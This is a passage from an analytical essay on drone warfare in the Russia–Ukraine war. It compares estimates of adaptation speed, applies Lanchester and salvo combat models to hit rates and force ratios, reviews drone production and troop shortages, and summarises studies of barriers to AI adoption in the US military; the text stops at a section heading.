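Estimates of the adaptation cycle run from two weeks to seven months, partly because they measure different things. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian drones at the research organisation CNA, and the war correspondent David Kirichenko. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, written for the Hudson Institute, looks at the war from a French perspective. Honcharuk (2026), in *Time Domain*, draws on his own work with Ukrainian units. He was Ukraine's prime minister in 2019 and 2020 and now chairs the board of a company that makes autonomous weapons.

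| Source | Length of cycle | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Strategist | 7 months in 2022, 5–6 in 2023, 3–4 in 2024, 4–6 weeks by early 2025 | how long a new technology stays in service | no method given |
| CEPA, quoting Bendett | 2 weeks to 3 months | development of new drones and defences | specialist's survey |
| CEPA, quoting Kirichenko | usually a few months, sometimes weeks | adaptation and countermeasure | reporter's judgement |
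| Molloy | 4–6 weeks | major changes to long-range drones | interviews |
| Fried | 4–6 weeks | necessary software updates | no method given |
| Honcharuk | about 6 weeks | improvements to a unit's next batch of drones | own experience |

Only The Strategist's series has figures for several years, and it shows the cycle shrinking to about a sixth of its original length. Nobody can check it without knowing who counted what. Such a count would also tend to make recent cycles look too short, because in early 2025 it could include a technology that had already come and gone, but not one that would last another two years. Cable-guided drones, for example, first drew notice in March 2024, and their range was still growing in 2026.

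The figures from Molloy, Fried and Honcharuk describe how often people change their own equipment, not how long the enemy takes to respond. The dated cases are a better guide to response time. In 2022 it took about six months for Ukraine to introduce camera drones, Russia to jam them and Ukraine to extend their range again. In 2026 Ukraine spent nearly six months recovering from the jet-powered Shahed and still has not fully recovered.

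Small changes to radios and software now seem to arrive within weeks. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, goes further, saying that each innovation gives a shorter advantage than the last. The jet-powered Shahed is a counterexample. An army facing a new kind of weapon still has to design a countermeasure, build thousands of copies and train crews, which takes months even in this war.

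### Workshops and factories

Honcharuk attributes Ukraine's speed to where it puts its engineers, who in the units he admires work under the same commander as the pilots, analysts and production line. These units fix overnight whatever failed on the last mission, improve the next batch of drones over about six weeks, and design a new generation over about six months. Lasar's Group, a National Guard unit, began making drones in a garage with $680,000 of leftover cash and parts from China. Its crews then received drones that suited their missions and no longer had to modify them near the front, which by Honcharuk's account cut the wait for an adapted drone from months to weeks.

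GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* also describes engineers in military units who work directly with private developers. They have many firms to choose from. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, counted 41 new aircraft companies in Ukraine in 2022 and 183 in 2024, and attributes nearly all of the growth to drones.

Ukrainian units earn points for filmed hits and use them to order equipment online, so units with better results can order more. The Strategist reports that some targets, such as Russian drone pilots, are worth more points. The government can therefore shift what thousands of crews target without giving an order, and makers whose drones hit their targets should win more business.

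By 2025 this freedom had also produced what The Strategist calls "a zoo of incompatible systems". Lyuba Shipovich runs Dignitas Ukraine, a volunteer group that supplies the army with technology. She said that certifying a mobile drone-repair workshop took nine months, although her organisation had written the criteria. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that the government can afford only about a third of what Ukraine's arms industry could produce.

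Russia relies more on central direction. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026), Ukraine usually innovates first, and Russia then copies the idea and scales it up through systematic experiments across its military districts. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a similar method for the Shahed, which Russia calls the Geran. Engineers try a modification in combat, then standardise it if it works or drop it if not, within weeks instead of years.

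Central direction may make Russia slower to invent things but quicker to spread them. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* estimated in 2025 that Russian changes followed Ukrainian ones by three to six months. Around the same time, Ukrainian tactical leaders told Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, that Russia had moved slightly ahead in tactical adaptation. Ryan writes in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* that Russia records improved tactics and distributes them along the whole front more systematically.

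### The Red Queen argument

*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) compares military innovation to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which one must run as hard as possible just to stay in the same place. It argues that each army keeps innovating because the other does, and that no advantage lasts.

Gradualists can take this as a reason to discount the speed of the race. Fried writes that countermeasures can erode an advantage within weeks, and concludes that drones have revolutionized tactics but have not decided the war. In early 2025, Ryan wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Why No One Is Winning in Ukraine* that Ukraine was updating some of its algorithms and drone software daily and both armies were learning faster, yet the front was close to a standstill.

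But the Red Queen argument is about the balance between two armies and does not show that war itself is changing slowly. Davis, who uses the argument, thinks cheap drones have transformed war. An army that stopped adapting in 2023 would still be flying its drones on two radio bands that every enemy jammer covers.

The core of Honcharuk's accelerationist reply is that gains cancel out only if both armies can keep up, so the side that adapts faster should win. He argues that a unit that updates its technology and tactics every six weeks will outperform one that does so once a year, even with fewer people and resources.

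His Ukrainian evidence is weaker than his logic. He finds that the successful units he looks at all have their own engineers and production, but he does not compare them with unsuccessful units, which may have them too. He also argues that Russia cannot replicate a cycle that arose from Ukraine's desperation, yet Russia has copied much of what that cycle produced.

He has a better case in wars where one side adapts much more slowly. In Myanmar, resistance groups took up drones quickly, while rigid doctrine and central procurement slowed the army. In the Red Sea, Yemen's Houthi movement went from simple drones in 2023 to one that flew more than 2,600 kilometres to Tel Aviv in July 2024, while Western navies fired million-dollar missiles at drones worth a few thousand dollars. Ukraine and Russia are unusually evenly matched, and they buy many of their parts, including spools of cable, from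 the same Chinese industry.

### Leads that lasted long enough to use

Even between these two armies, a lead sometimes lasted for months. In 2023 Russian jamming reduced the accuracy of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent. Kostiuk and colleagues write that accuracy was lowest at the height of Ukraine's counteroffensive, when Ukrainian gunners needed the shell most. Mines and deep defences would have hurt the offensive anyway, but a lead of a few months matters a great deal if it comes at the right time.

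Russia's lead in cable-guided drones lasted longer. By July 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, the governor of Donetsk region was reporting trouble getting aid into Pokrovsk and two other cities because Russian FPV drones, especially cable-guided ones, covered every road. The institute later judged that a months-long campaign against Ukrainian supplies had probably enabled Russia's advances near Pokrovsk and then near Huliaipole, where Russia moved much faster than elsewhere. That campaign also used glide bombs and Shaheds, so the institute does not attribute the advances to cable-guided drones alone. Even with this lead, Russia took little ground in 2025.

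Ukraine has held the lead in the Black Sea since 2022. Russia has tried booms, nets and patrol boats against Ukraine's drone boats, and Kostiuk and colleagues say these have made the port of Novorossiysk a hard target. But Ukraine kept changing the boats. Horowitz and colleagues report that in 2025 the boats shot down a Russian helicopter and Su-30 fighter aircraft with missiles. The race of measure and countermeasure is a draw only when both sides have similar things to lose. Russia could not restore the balance by copying the boats, because Ukraine has almost no navy left for them to sink.

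An army can also slow its opponent by destroying the opponent's countermeasures. Between June 2025 and March 2026, Ukraine made confirmed strikes on 237 Russian air-defence targets and 196 electronic warfare systems, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Ukraine is mastering 21st-century warfare*. Horowitz and colleagues judged in mid-2026 that Ukraine was fielding drones faster than Russia could develop effective counters, and linked this to small territorial gains. The US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute found the front deadlocked again by late spring, but reported a consensus among experts that Ukraine was in a stronger position than a year earlier.

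Some leads depend on a supplier. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russian forces' use of Starlink, the satellite internet network of the American company SpaceX, which can refuse service to individual terminals. Horowitz and colleagues credit Ukraine's advance that month mainly to the growing scale of its drone operations, but the advance came so close to the restriction that it is hard to say how much the drones and the restriction each contributed. Ukraine had copied the cable-guided drone within a week, but Russia could not copy Starlink that quickly. A lead in frontier AI might be equally hard to copy.

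A supplier can also withdraw the advantage. Kryzhanivska reports that in November 2026 SpaceX extended speed limits on Starshield, its service for governments, to all Ukrainian-held territory and the front line. The limits hampered both the helicopter crews hunting Shahed drones and the fast interceptors Ukraine had built to catch jet-powered Shaheds. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed.

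## Whether better technology can make up for smaller numbers

Ukraine needs its technical leads because Russia has more of almost everything else. In *How Ukraine Built a War Fighting State*, a July 2026 essay, Vernon estimates that Russia's population is about five times as large as Ukraine's. Gradualists expect numbers like that to decide a long war, while accelerationists expect better weapons to make up for them. How much better the weapons must be can be partly worked out with arithmetic that is more than a century old.

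### Lanchester's two laws

The formula for Russian losses that Kasapoğlu takes from Frederick Lanchester is one half of a pair. *U* and *R* are the numbers of Ukrainian and Russian soldiers fighting, and *u* and *r* are the numbers of enemy soldiers that each of them puts out of action per day:

- Russian losses per day = *u* × *U*
- Ukrainian losses per day = *r* × *R*

The armies are evenly matched when both lose the same fraction of their strength each day. Russia loses the fraction *uU* ÷ *R* and Ukraine loses *rR* ÷ *U*, and these are equal when *uU*² = *rR*². The square law gets its name because numbers are squared in this equation, while effectiveness is not. A Ukrainian force outnumbered 3 to 1 therefore needs soldiers nine times as effective as Russia's to be evenly matched.

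Numbers count twice here because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more people. That holds when soldiers aim at enemies they can see. Gunners who shell a wood without seeing anyone in it will hit more people if the wood is full, so extra soldiers no longer dilute the enemy's fire. Losses then depend on the size of both armies:

- Russian losses per day = *u* × *U* × *R*
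- Ukrainian losses per day = *r* × *R* × *U*

In this version, called the linear law, *u* is the fraction of the Russian force that one Ukrainian soldier puts out of action per day, and *r* is the reverse. The armies are evenly matched when *uU* = *rR*, so a force outnumbered 3 to 1 needs a rate only three times its opponent's. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand fighting and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire. Some analysts raise the force ratio to the power of 1.5, halfway between the two laws.

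| Odds against the smaller force | Advantage needed, linear law | Advantage needed, power of 1.5 | Advantage needed, square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 3 to 1 | 3 times | 5.2 times | 9 times |
| 5 to 1 | 5 times | 11 times | 25 times |

### From hit rates to odds

Pilots and drone makers report hit rates of about 20 per cent for an ordinary pilot and 80 per cent with AI guidance. A fourfold gain would make up for being outnumbered 2 to 1 under the square law and 4 to 1 under the linear law.

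But the hit rate is only one part of *u*. The casualties a crew inflicts each day also depend on how many drones it launches, how many get near the target, whether it can find anyone to attack, and how much damage the warhead does. Suppose a third of the drones never come close enough to lock on. Guidance then raises the success rate from 20 to 53 per cent, making it 2.7 times as high. Suppose also that drones cause three-quarters of Russian casualties and no other weapon improves. The army as a whole becomes 2.25 times as effective, which under the square law offsets a numerical disadvantage of only 1.5 to 1.

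Even that would help a great deal at the front. Warwick Powell, an adjunct professor in Queensland who has modelled the war, estimates that 450,000 to 550,000 Ukrainians face 600,000 to 700,000 Russians in the theatre. At the midpoints, Russia has 1.3 soldiers for each Ukrainian one, and under the square law Ukraine could offset that by making each soldier 1.7 times as effective as a Russian one. No guidance module could come close to offsetting Russia's fivefold advantage in population, but that advantage affects the fighting only as fast as Russia can recruit.

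The gain also disappears if Russia makes the same improvement. When *u* and *r* rise together, the break-even odds stay the same but both armies lose people faster, so a technology that both sides copy quickly can hurt the side with fewer replacements.

### A forecast from the equations

Powell's model is the most explicit attempt to predict this war with Lanchester's mathematics. According to multipolaritypod's *Formula developed by long-dead British polymath shows one side nearing defeat* (May 2026), he counts a soldier as one unit of fighting power, an armoured vehicle as ten and a shell as a hundredth. Each day he subtracts losses and adds replacements. Once Ukraine falls below 73 per cent of its peak strength, he multiplies its losses by 2.5 to represent breakthroughs, and at 50 per cent he expects collapse. He forecast that Ukraine would fall below 73 per cent between July and September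 2026, and that Russia's advance would then speed up to 5 to 10 kilometres a day.

The front had barely moved when the window closed, and the model had gone wrong before then. Turchin's *Is Ukraine-Russia War Entering the End Game?* reports that Powell put Ukraine's effective strength at 320,000 to 380,000 by mid-May, down from 550,000 and already below the threshold. At the slowest net loss Powell gave, 900 a day, about 200,000 would remain in early December, which by his own reckoning is far too few to hold the line. Either he overestimated Ukraine's losses or an army with enough drones can hold a front with many fewer soldiers than earlier armies needed. His list of weapons omits drones, which cause most of the casualties.

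Peter Turchin, an emeritus professor at the University of Connecticut, published a Lanchester-based forecast of Ukrainian defeat in 2023. He has since acknowledged that he was wrong to assume artillery would remain the main killer, and that plentiful drones may let a smaller force keep defending. He still doubts that drones change the outcome much, because an army's losses matter whatever weapon inflicts them. In *War in Ukraine VII* (August 2025), he wrote that, given his model, it would be surprising if Ukraine were still fighting after February 2027, which is now less than three months away.

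The equations fit older battles poorly too. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tested the square law on the battles of Kursk in 1943 and Iwo Jima in 1945. The law's estimate of German strength was off by about 7 per cent in the opening phase of Kursk, and in several tests it was less accurate than guessing the average. The paper's more elaborate model did much better, but it was describing past battles rather than predicting new ones.

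### Salvos and the danger of massing

Lanchester pictured a steady stream of bullets that nobody could stop in flight. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, wanted an equation for warships that fire a few missiles at once, some of which the other side will shoot down. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, calculated the ships lost by taking the well-aimed missiles, subtracting those that the defenders destroy, and dividing by the number of hits it takes to put one ship out of action. When force *A* fires at force *B*, that is:

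Δ*B* = (*αA* − *b*₃*B*) ÷ *b*₁

Here *α* is the number of well-aimed missiles from each ship in *A*, *b*₃ is the number of those missiles that each ship in *B* destroys, and *b*₁ is the number of hits needed to disable one ship in *B*. A matching equation gives *A*'s losses.

Subtracting the drones that are stopped from those that arrive makes results change sharply. Say ten armoured vehicles are crossing a field, and each can stop two drones and survive one hit but not two. If 20 well-aimed drones arrive together, the vehicles stop them all. If 40 arrive, 20 get through, two per vehicle, and disable all ten. Crews that launch 50 drones at a 20 per cent hit rate send only ten accurate ones, which the vehicles stop. At 80 per cent they send 40 and disable the whole column. Better guidance can therefore matter much more in a salvo than Lanchester's laws suggest, but so can better defence. If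 each vehicle could stop four drones, the same 40 would disable none of them.

Hughes concluded that if one fleet has twice as many ships as another, each ship in the smaller fleet needs twice the striking power, defensive firepower and ability to absorb hits for the fleets to be evenly matched. Guidance software improves only striking power, so it doesn't help a soldier survive a drone.

Davis, the American colonel who compares military innovation to the Red Queen's race, argued in December 2025 that drones have split the battlefield into a part that follows Hughes's model and a part that follows Lanchester's. He borrows the term "zone of contestation" from the land-warfare researcher Jack Watling for ground where each side can find and hit the other. A large formation there alerts more sensors and attracts more drones, so the enemy destroys it before it can fight. Troops have to cross in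 small groups, suppress the enemy's drones and sensors, and gather only for the assault, when concentrating still gives them the advantage Lanchester described. They must then scatter again because otherwise, as Watling warned, an infantry company wins its attack and is then destroyed on the position it has taken.

Davis illustrates the point with a tank approaching a single drone operator. The operator can send six drones, one after another, before the tank gets within its firing range of about 2.5 kilometres. If each drone has a 20 per cent chance of hitting, the chance that at least one hits is 74 per cent. AI guidance would make a hit almost certain, but the tank is already likely to be hit without it.

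His account fits the behaviour of Russian infantry. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, says in UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that assault groups once numbered in the dozens and now often consist of a few people. The account's claim that drones are salvos fits less well, because most FPV attacks still involve one crew flying one drone at a time. Hughes's equation suits an attack by many crews at once on an armoured column, and the Shahed raids on cities, in which Russia launches more drones in a night than the defenders can stop. Lanchester's linear law comes closer to describing crews hunting for pairs of soldiers hidden in a tree line, since their success depends on how many people there are to find. The square law applies best to the short firefight at the end of an assault.

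These equations all leave out the cutting of supply roads, the quality of commanders and the weeks it takes to counter a new jammer. Hughes acknowledged a more general limit, citing a 1990 study by T. R. Beall which found that simple equations reproduce historical naval battles well if they start from the hit rates and firing times that actually occurred. Without those figures, no model, however complex, could have predicted the results.

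### Drones, shells and interceptors

Production is easier to count than effectiveness, although Ukrainian officials supply nearly all the figures. *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press) reports a deputy defence minister's total for Ukraine's output, and *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports President Zelensky's. The main source for Russia's output is Ukrainian intelligence. *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (Romanenko, 2026) and *Ukraine’s top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) both report it as relayed by Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief. Ukraine's General Staff also told RBC-Ukraine (2026) that Russia's plan for 2026 was three million drones above the year before.

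| Output | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones, 2023 | 800,000 | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukrainian drones, 2024 | 2.2 million | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukrainian drones, 2025 | at least 4 million | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukrainian drones, yearly rate in July 2026 | 10 million | Struck-Feshchenko |
| Ukrainian FPV drones, 2026 | 8–9 million | UA.NEWS |
| Russian FPV drones, 2025 | about 4 million | implied by RBC-Ukraine |
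| Russian FPV drones, 2026 plan | 7.3 million | Romanenko |
| Russian long-range drones, January 2026 | 404 a day, with a target of 1,000 | Free Malaysia Today |
| Russian artillery shells | 4–5 million a year | multipolaritypod |
| American 155-millimetre shells, 2025 | 50,000 a month | Davis |

The Ukrainian totals for 2026 don't all count the same machines, and in June Horowitz and colleagues expected only 5 to 6 million. Even so, Ukraine builds FPV drones on a similar scale to Russia, whose economy is several times larger. At the front, Ukraine had a 1.5-to-1 advantage in FPV drones in June, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026), which again relies on Syrskyi.

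Ukraine could catch up because FPV drones are cheap and can be made without large factories. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), they began as a response to the 2023 shell shortage, and more than 160 companies now make them. Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 FPV drones, so even a one-in-ten success rate gives 13 hits for the price of one missile. He assumes that the missile always hits, which favors the missile, and that a drone's hit does as much damage, which favors the drone, but the gap is too wide for either assumption to close.

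Ukraine could not match Russia's artillery. Powell says Russia fires five to ten times as many shells, and estimates that Ukraine receives only 20,000 to 40,000 a month. Yet Russia's advance almost stopped in 2026. This counts against measuring industrial strength in shells, though Russian artillery and glide bombs still force Ukrainian infantry to stay scattered.

Output matters most visibly in the air war. Russia builds 404 long-range drones a day, so it makes more of them in two days than the 740 Patriot interceptors that Powell gives as a year's production. The daily figure may include decoys or simpler types, since a *New York Times* estimate from September 2025, cited by RBC-Ukraine (2026), was only about 30,000 attack drones a year. Even at that rate, Russia would match a year's Patriot output in about nine days. Ukraine fills the gap with mass-produced interceptor drones, and Vernon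 writes that these now account for most of the Shaheds it destroys.

Money also limits how many weapons Ukraine can make. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that $25 billion to $40 billion of its arms-making capacity stands idle for lack of funds. The European Union has set aside €6 billion for Ukrainian drones out of a two-year loan of €90 billion, and at $500 apiece that €6 billion would buy roughly 14 million FPV drones. So a country can field more precise mass than its own size would allow if rich allies are willing to pay. Vernon thinks Ukraine would lose without its allies.

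China supplies both sides, and it could do more damage to either army's drone output than bombing has. In the first year of the war nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components, according to Horowitz and colleagues, and by 2025 the share had fallen to around 38 per cent. An expert in Science at Risk's *The FPV war* says that Ukrainian parts now match the Chinese ones and are often better. The fall is progress, but it does not show where Ukrainian manufacturers buy the magnets, battery cells and chips inside their own components. If factory output does decide wars again, China is best placed to benefit because it makes most of the world's small drones.

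### Why infantry remain short

Ukraine's drone output has multiplied, but its army is still short of soldiers. In *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters*, an Associated Press report, Kullab (2026) found that some units were at half strength in October 2026 and that commanders had too few people to exploit the advantages their drones gave them. A deputy battalion commander near Pokrovsk said his unit could barely hold its sector and that advancing "would inevitably mean greater losses".

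Part of the cause is that the pool of men aged 25 to 60 is small after years of emigration and displacement, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026). More important, many of them will not serve. Magyar Nemzet's *Nemcsak az oroszokkal nem bír Zelenszkij* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the defence minister put the number of soldiers absent without leave at about 200,000 and the number of men avoiding mobilisation at 2 million. Magyar Nemzet is a Hungarian paper hostile to Zelensky, but the figures come from his own minister. The soldiers absent without leave alone equal about two-fifths of the force that Powell counts in the theatre. Turchin cites a rise in complaints about enlistment officers from 18 in 2022 to 6,127 in 2025, and 117 violent attacks on them in the first four months of 2026.

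Vernon blames commanders who waste lives in frontal assaults, because stories of those assaults deter recruits. Leadership seems to matter. In *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), the brigade's commander says that as many as 380 soldiers a month were leaving without permission when he took over in the spring, and that recruitment and retention improved afterwards. He is describing his own success, so his claim calls for some caution. The army has also let absentees return without punishment and choose their unit, which Vernon thinks moves soldiers towards the better commanders.

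Drones relieve this shortage less than one would expect from their numbers. They need pilots, mechanics, armourers and people to update the code, and soldiers must still occupy the positions that drones clear. Davis quotes Watling's finding that "automation does not lead to leaner land forces". Ground robots now carry supplies and wounded soldiers on routes too dangerous for trucks, but Vernon reports that one robot may need several operators and last only five or six trips.

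Russia's supply of soldiers has also tightened. A NATO official counted 455,000 Russians killed and wounded in 2026 against about 415,000 recruits, the first year in which losses exceeded recruitment, according to Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026). Ukrainian drones caused a large share of these casualties. Some of the wounded return to duty, so the army has shrunk by less than 40,000. The war is still one of attrition, though, and Russia could order another mobilisation, which Ukraine's government would find very hard to match.

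### Who can claim precise mass

Both camps cite the large numbers of cheap, accurate drones as evidence for their side. Accelerationists stress the drones' accuracy, because they expect software to multiply the value of every weapon. Gradualists stress the numbers, and see the war as a return to a contest between factories, with drones in place of shells. RUSI's *The Attritional Art of War* argues that attritional wars depend on the industrial capacity to replace losses, and the Harvard Kennedy School Student Review's *U.S. National Security Policymakers Are Learning (Some Of) The Wrong Lessons* points out that both armies have adapted but still need huge amounts of equipment and people.

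Mick Ryan takes a position between them in ChinaTalk's *War*. He says industrial capacity won the Second World War, but for the side that mobilised it most cleverly, while Germany left much of its workforce in household service until years into the war. Davis also sees no conflict between better technology and larger numbers. He cites the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If software lets one drone do the work of four, armies may well buy more drones because each is better value.

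The two readings predict different things. If software already multiplied the effect of every weapon, Russian losses should have risen faster than the number of Ukrainian drones. They have risen much more slowly. Drone deliveries in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). Yet Ukraine's General Staff counted an average of about 41,000 Russian losses a month in 2026, based on totals in Kyiv Independent's *'One regiment a day'* (2026), fewer than the 49,100 it had claimed for January 2025. Even the record month, November 2026, was only 39 per cent above that earlier peak. There are more drones, but soldiers hide better, and many drones now attack trucks, radars and other drones, which casualty counts don't include. AI guided only a small share of hits for most of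 this period, so the figures are evidence against the claim that software has already multiplied the effect of every weapon, but weaker evidence about whether it will.

The strongest evidence that better software can make up for smaller numbers comes from the Hornet, a guided mid-range drone. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, equal to about half of one per cent of the FPV drones it made over the same period. Strikes of this kind helped to close Russian supply roads, which millions of short-range drones had not done. But much of that success came from the Hornet's longer range. Hornets also reached the front in the same year that Ukraine took the lead in FPV numbers and Russia lost Starlink, so nobody can yet say how much each factor contributed.

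Staffing may be the better measure, because software that replaces soldiers should let each one handle more drones. Russia, however, planned to expand its drone troops faster than its FPV drone output in 2026. The troops numbered 80,000 at the start of the year and were to reach 165,500 during it, according to Ukrinform's *Syrskyi*, while FPV output was to rise by about 70 per cent. The comparison is rough because other Russian units also fly FPV drones. Still, Russia's general staff would be unlikely to plan to double its drone troops if it expected AI to take over pilots' work that year.

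## Whether other militaries would change as fast as Ukraine's

Ukraine made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and at least 4 million in 2025. Whether other armies could change that fast depends on what made it possible. If the technology itself was the cause, other countries should be able to move at a similar pace, since any of them can buy the same motors, cameras and radios. Ukraine may instead have changed quickly because it was fighting for survival with too few tanks, aircraft and shells. In that case, an army at peace with plenty of all three would probably take much longer.

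Two comparisons from within the war help separate these explanations. Russia has large stocks of older weapons and nobody is threatening its existence, yet it has copied most Ukrainian innovations within months. An army therefore doesn't have to be desperate to move fast, though it may have to be at war. Even a desperate Ukraine was slow to put a complicated weapon, the F-16 fighter, into use. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send the jets, but the first arrived in August 2024, and pilots needed several more months, and had several crashes, before they could fly them consistently. The fastest changes seem to have needed both a war and cheap weapons that soldiers could break without much loss.

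In Breaking Defense's *Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine's drone war* (2026), Kathleen McInnis and Ollie Shepers attribute Ukraine's speed partly to quick feedback between front-line units and manufacturers. They write that any government can buy the drones, but that this feedback system is the hardest part to copy. Their company brings Ukrainian drone technology to American buyers, so they gain if readers agree that Ukrainian experience is scarce.

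Sudan's civil war supports the distinction between buying drones and learning to improve them. *Are All Wars Now Drone Wars?* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) describes how the army used drones from Turkey, Egypt and Iran to help retake the capital, Khartoum. Its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, then obtained Chinese drones through the United Arab Emirates and used them to help capture the city of El Fasher. Both sides gained powerful weapons quickly, without an industry like Ukraine's, because foreign governments supplied them, but they depend on those suppliers for further improvements.

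### Ten Ukrainians at Hedgehog 2025

The best-known evidence about how a NATO force would cope is Hedgehog 2025, an exercise held in Estonia in May 2025. It involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries, with Ukrainian drone specialists playing part of the enemy. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that in one scenario a NATO battle group of several thousand troops had advanced without properly hiding its tents and vehicles. In about half a day, a team of about ten Ukrainians scored mock hits on 17 armoured vehicles and made about 30 other strikes.

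That result probably overstates what ten people could do in a war. Jajcay's team in Donbas hit the intended target and exploded in 43 per cent of its sorties. At that rate, 47 successful strikes would take about 110 flights, a very hard pace for ten people even if every drone worked and no crew had to wait for a radio channel. Real drone crews also come under attack. Justin Bronk, writing for RUSI in August 2025, reported that Ukrainian operators were suffering rising casualties because Russian forces had become good at locating their hiding places and hitting them with artillery, glide bombs and drones.

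The Hedgehog exercise is better evidence that the troops were unprepared. Footage of drones hunting parked vehicles had been available for two years, yet soldiers still left their own in view. Zagorodnyuk writes more generally that exercises and war games in 2025 revealed "a shocking lack of preparedness" in the alliance. Gradualists can point to this as a case of slow learning from another country's war. But Hedgehog tested the troops on what would have been the first day of a war, and armies under fire can learn quickly. Ukraine's senior commanders at first resisted FPV drones and fibre-optic cable because they looked too crude.

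### Steckler's eight barriers

The most detailed study of the pace of change in the US military is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who is now a researcher at the institute GovAI, drew on his own service and on interviews with officials, Ukrainian soldiers, academics and people in the arms industry. Using autonomous drones as his case study, he sorted everything that might delay them into eight groups and asked how a total war against an equal opponent, such as China, would affect each.

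| Barrier | How it slows change | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry enough computing power to judge unfamiliar scenes reliably. | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain. |
| Cultural inertia | Officers fit new machines into the ways of fighting on which they built their careers. | Resistance persists at first, then gives way. |
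| Bureaucratic processes | Purchasing rules suit twenty-year programmes, while AI changes in weeks. | Procedures speed up quickly. |
| Political obstacles | Congress, companies and voters protect old weapons or oppose new ones. | Most opposition disappears early. |
| Industrial challenges | American factories cannot make drones by the million without Chinese parts. | Output rises, but high wages and missing components remain. |
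| Testing and evaluation | Weapons must prove safe and reliable before troops receive them. | Tests get shorter, but a minimum standard remains. |
| Integration complexities | Units need training, doctrine, spare parts and confidence in the machine. | Integration at scale stays difficult. |
| Oversight constraints | People take time to approve missions and the use of force. | Some approvals speed up, but commanders keep their authority. |

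The Army's pairing of Apache helicopters with Shadow drones shows how the barriers reinforce one another. In Iraq in 2006, a task force using both aircraft reported that its success rate had risen from 80 per cent to as much as 95. The Army later assigned the older Shadow to assist the Apache, which could launch faster and fly in worse weather. Companies began leaving their Shadows behind on combat deployments. Commanders still had reasons to report success, and the programme lasted until 2025. The Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly because it had persisted with the pairing.

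More recent efforts to move faster have also fallen short. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly against jamming in Ukraine.

Price is a large part of the difficulty. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules restrict Chinese parts in weapons. That is one company's estimate, but lower wages alone make Ukrainian drones cheaper. A Kyiv drone maker pays its average worker about $500 a month, roughly a tenth of what a comparable American earns. Ukraine also cut its approval time for uncrewed weapons from one or two years to as little as two weeks, since a unit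 can throw away a $500 drone that fails.

One American drone did reach combat quickly. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a long-range attack drone reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it against Iran less than a year later. As with the first FPV drones, the design was simple and someone else had already shown that it worked. The slow cases in Steckler's study mostly involve more complicated aircraft, so LUCAS supports the view that speed depends heavily on what an army is trying to adopt. It isn't yet clear whether SpektreWorks can make the drones in large numbers.

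Steckler classifies obstacles but does not measure how many years of delay each one causes, and he deliberately chose one of the hardest uses of AI. Both camps can still use his study. Gradualists can cite his conclusion that the equipment and training a force has before a war will matter far more than what it improvises once the war starts. For example, American officers in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. America mobilised quickly in the Second World War, but it had two years to prepare before it joined, and it still lost more of its hurriedly built B-29 bombers to engine trouble than to the enemy.

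Accelerationists can answer that much of the table describes peacetime habits. If a great-power war would end political opposition, speed up purchasing and eventually overcome cultural resistance, then the Pentagon's slowness in 2026 is weak evidence of how it would act under attack. Steckler's remaining barriers are also lower for software than for drones. An army can install a new planning program on computers it already owns, without needing newly mined rare earths, and developers can test it without a firing range. The American war with Iran gave a large military a chance to use such software at scale.

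### Thousands of targets a day in Iran

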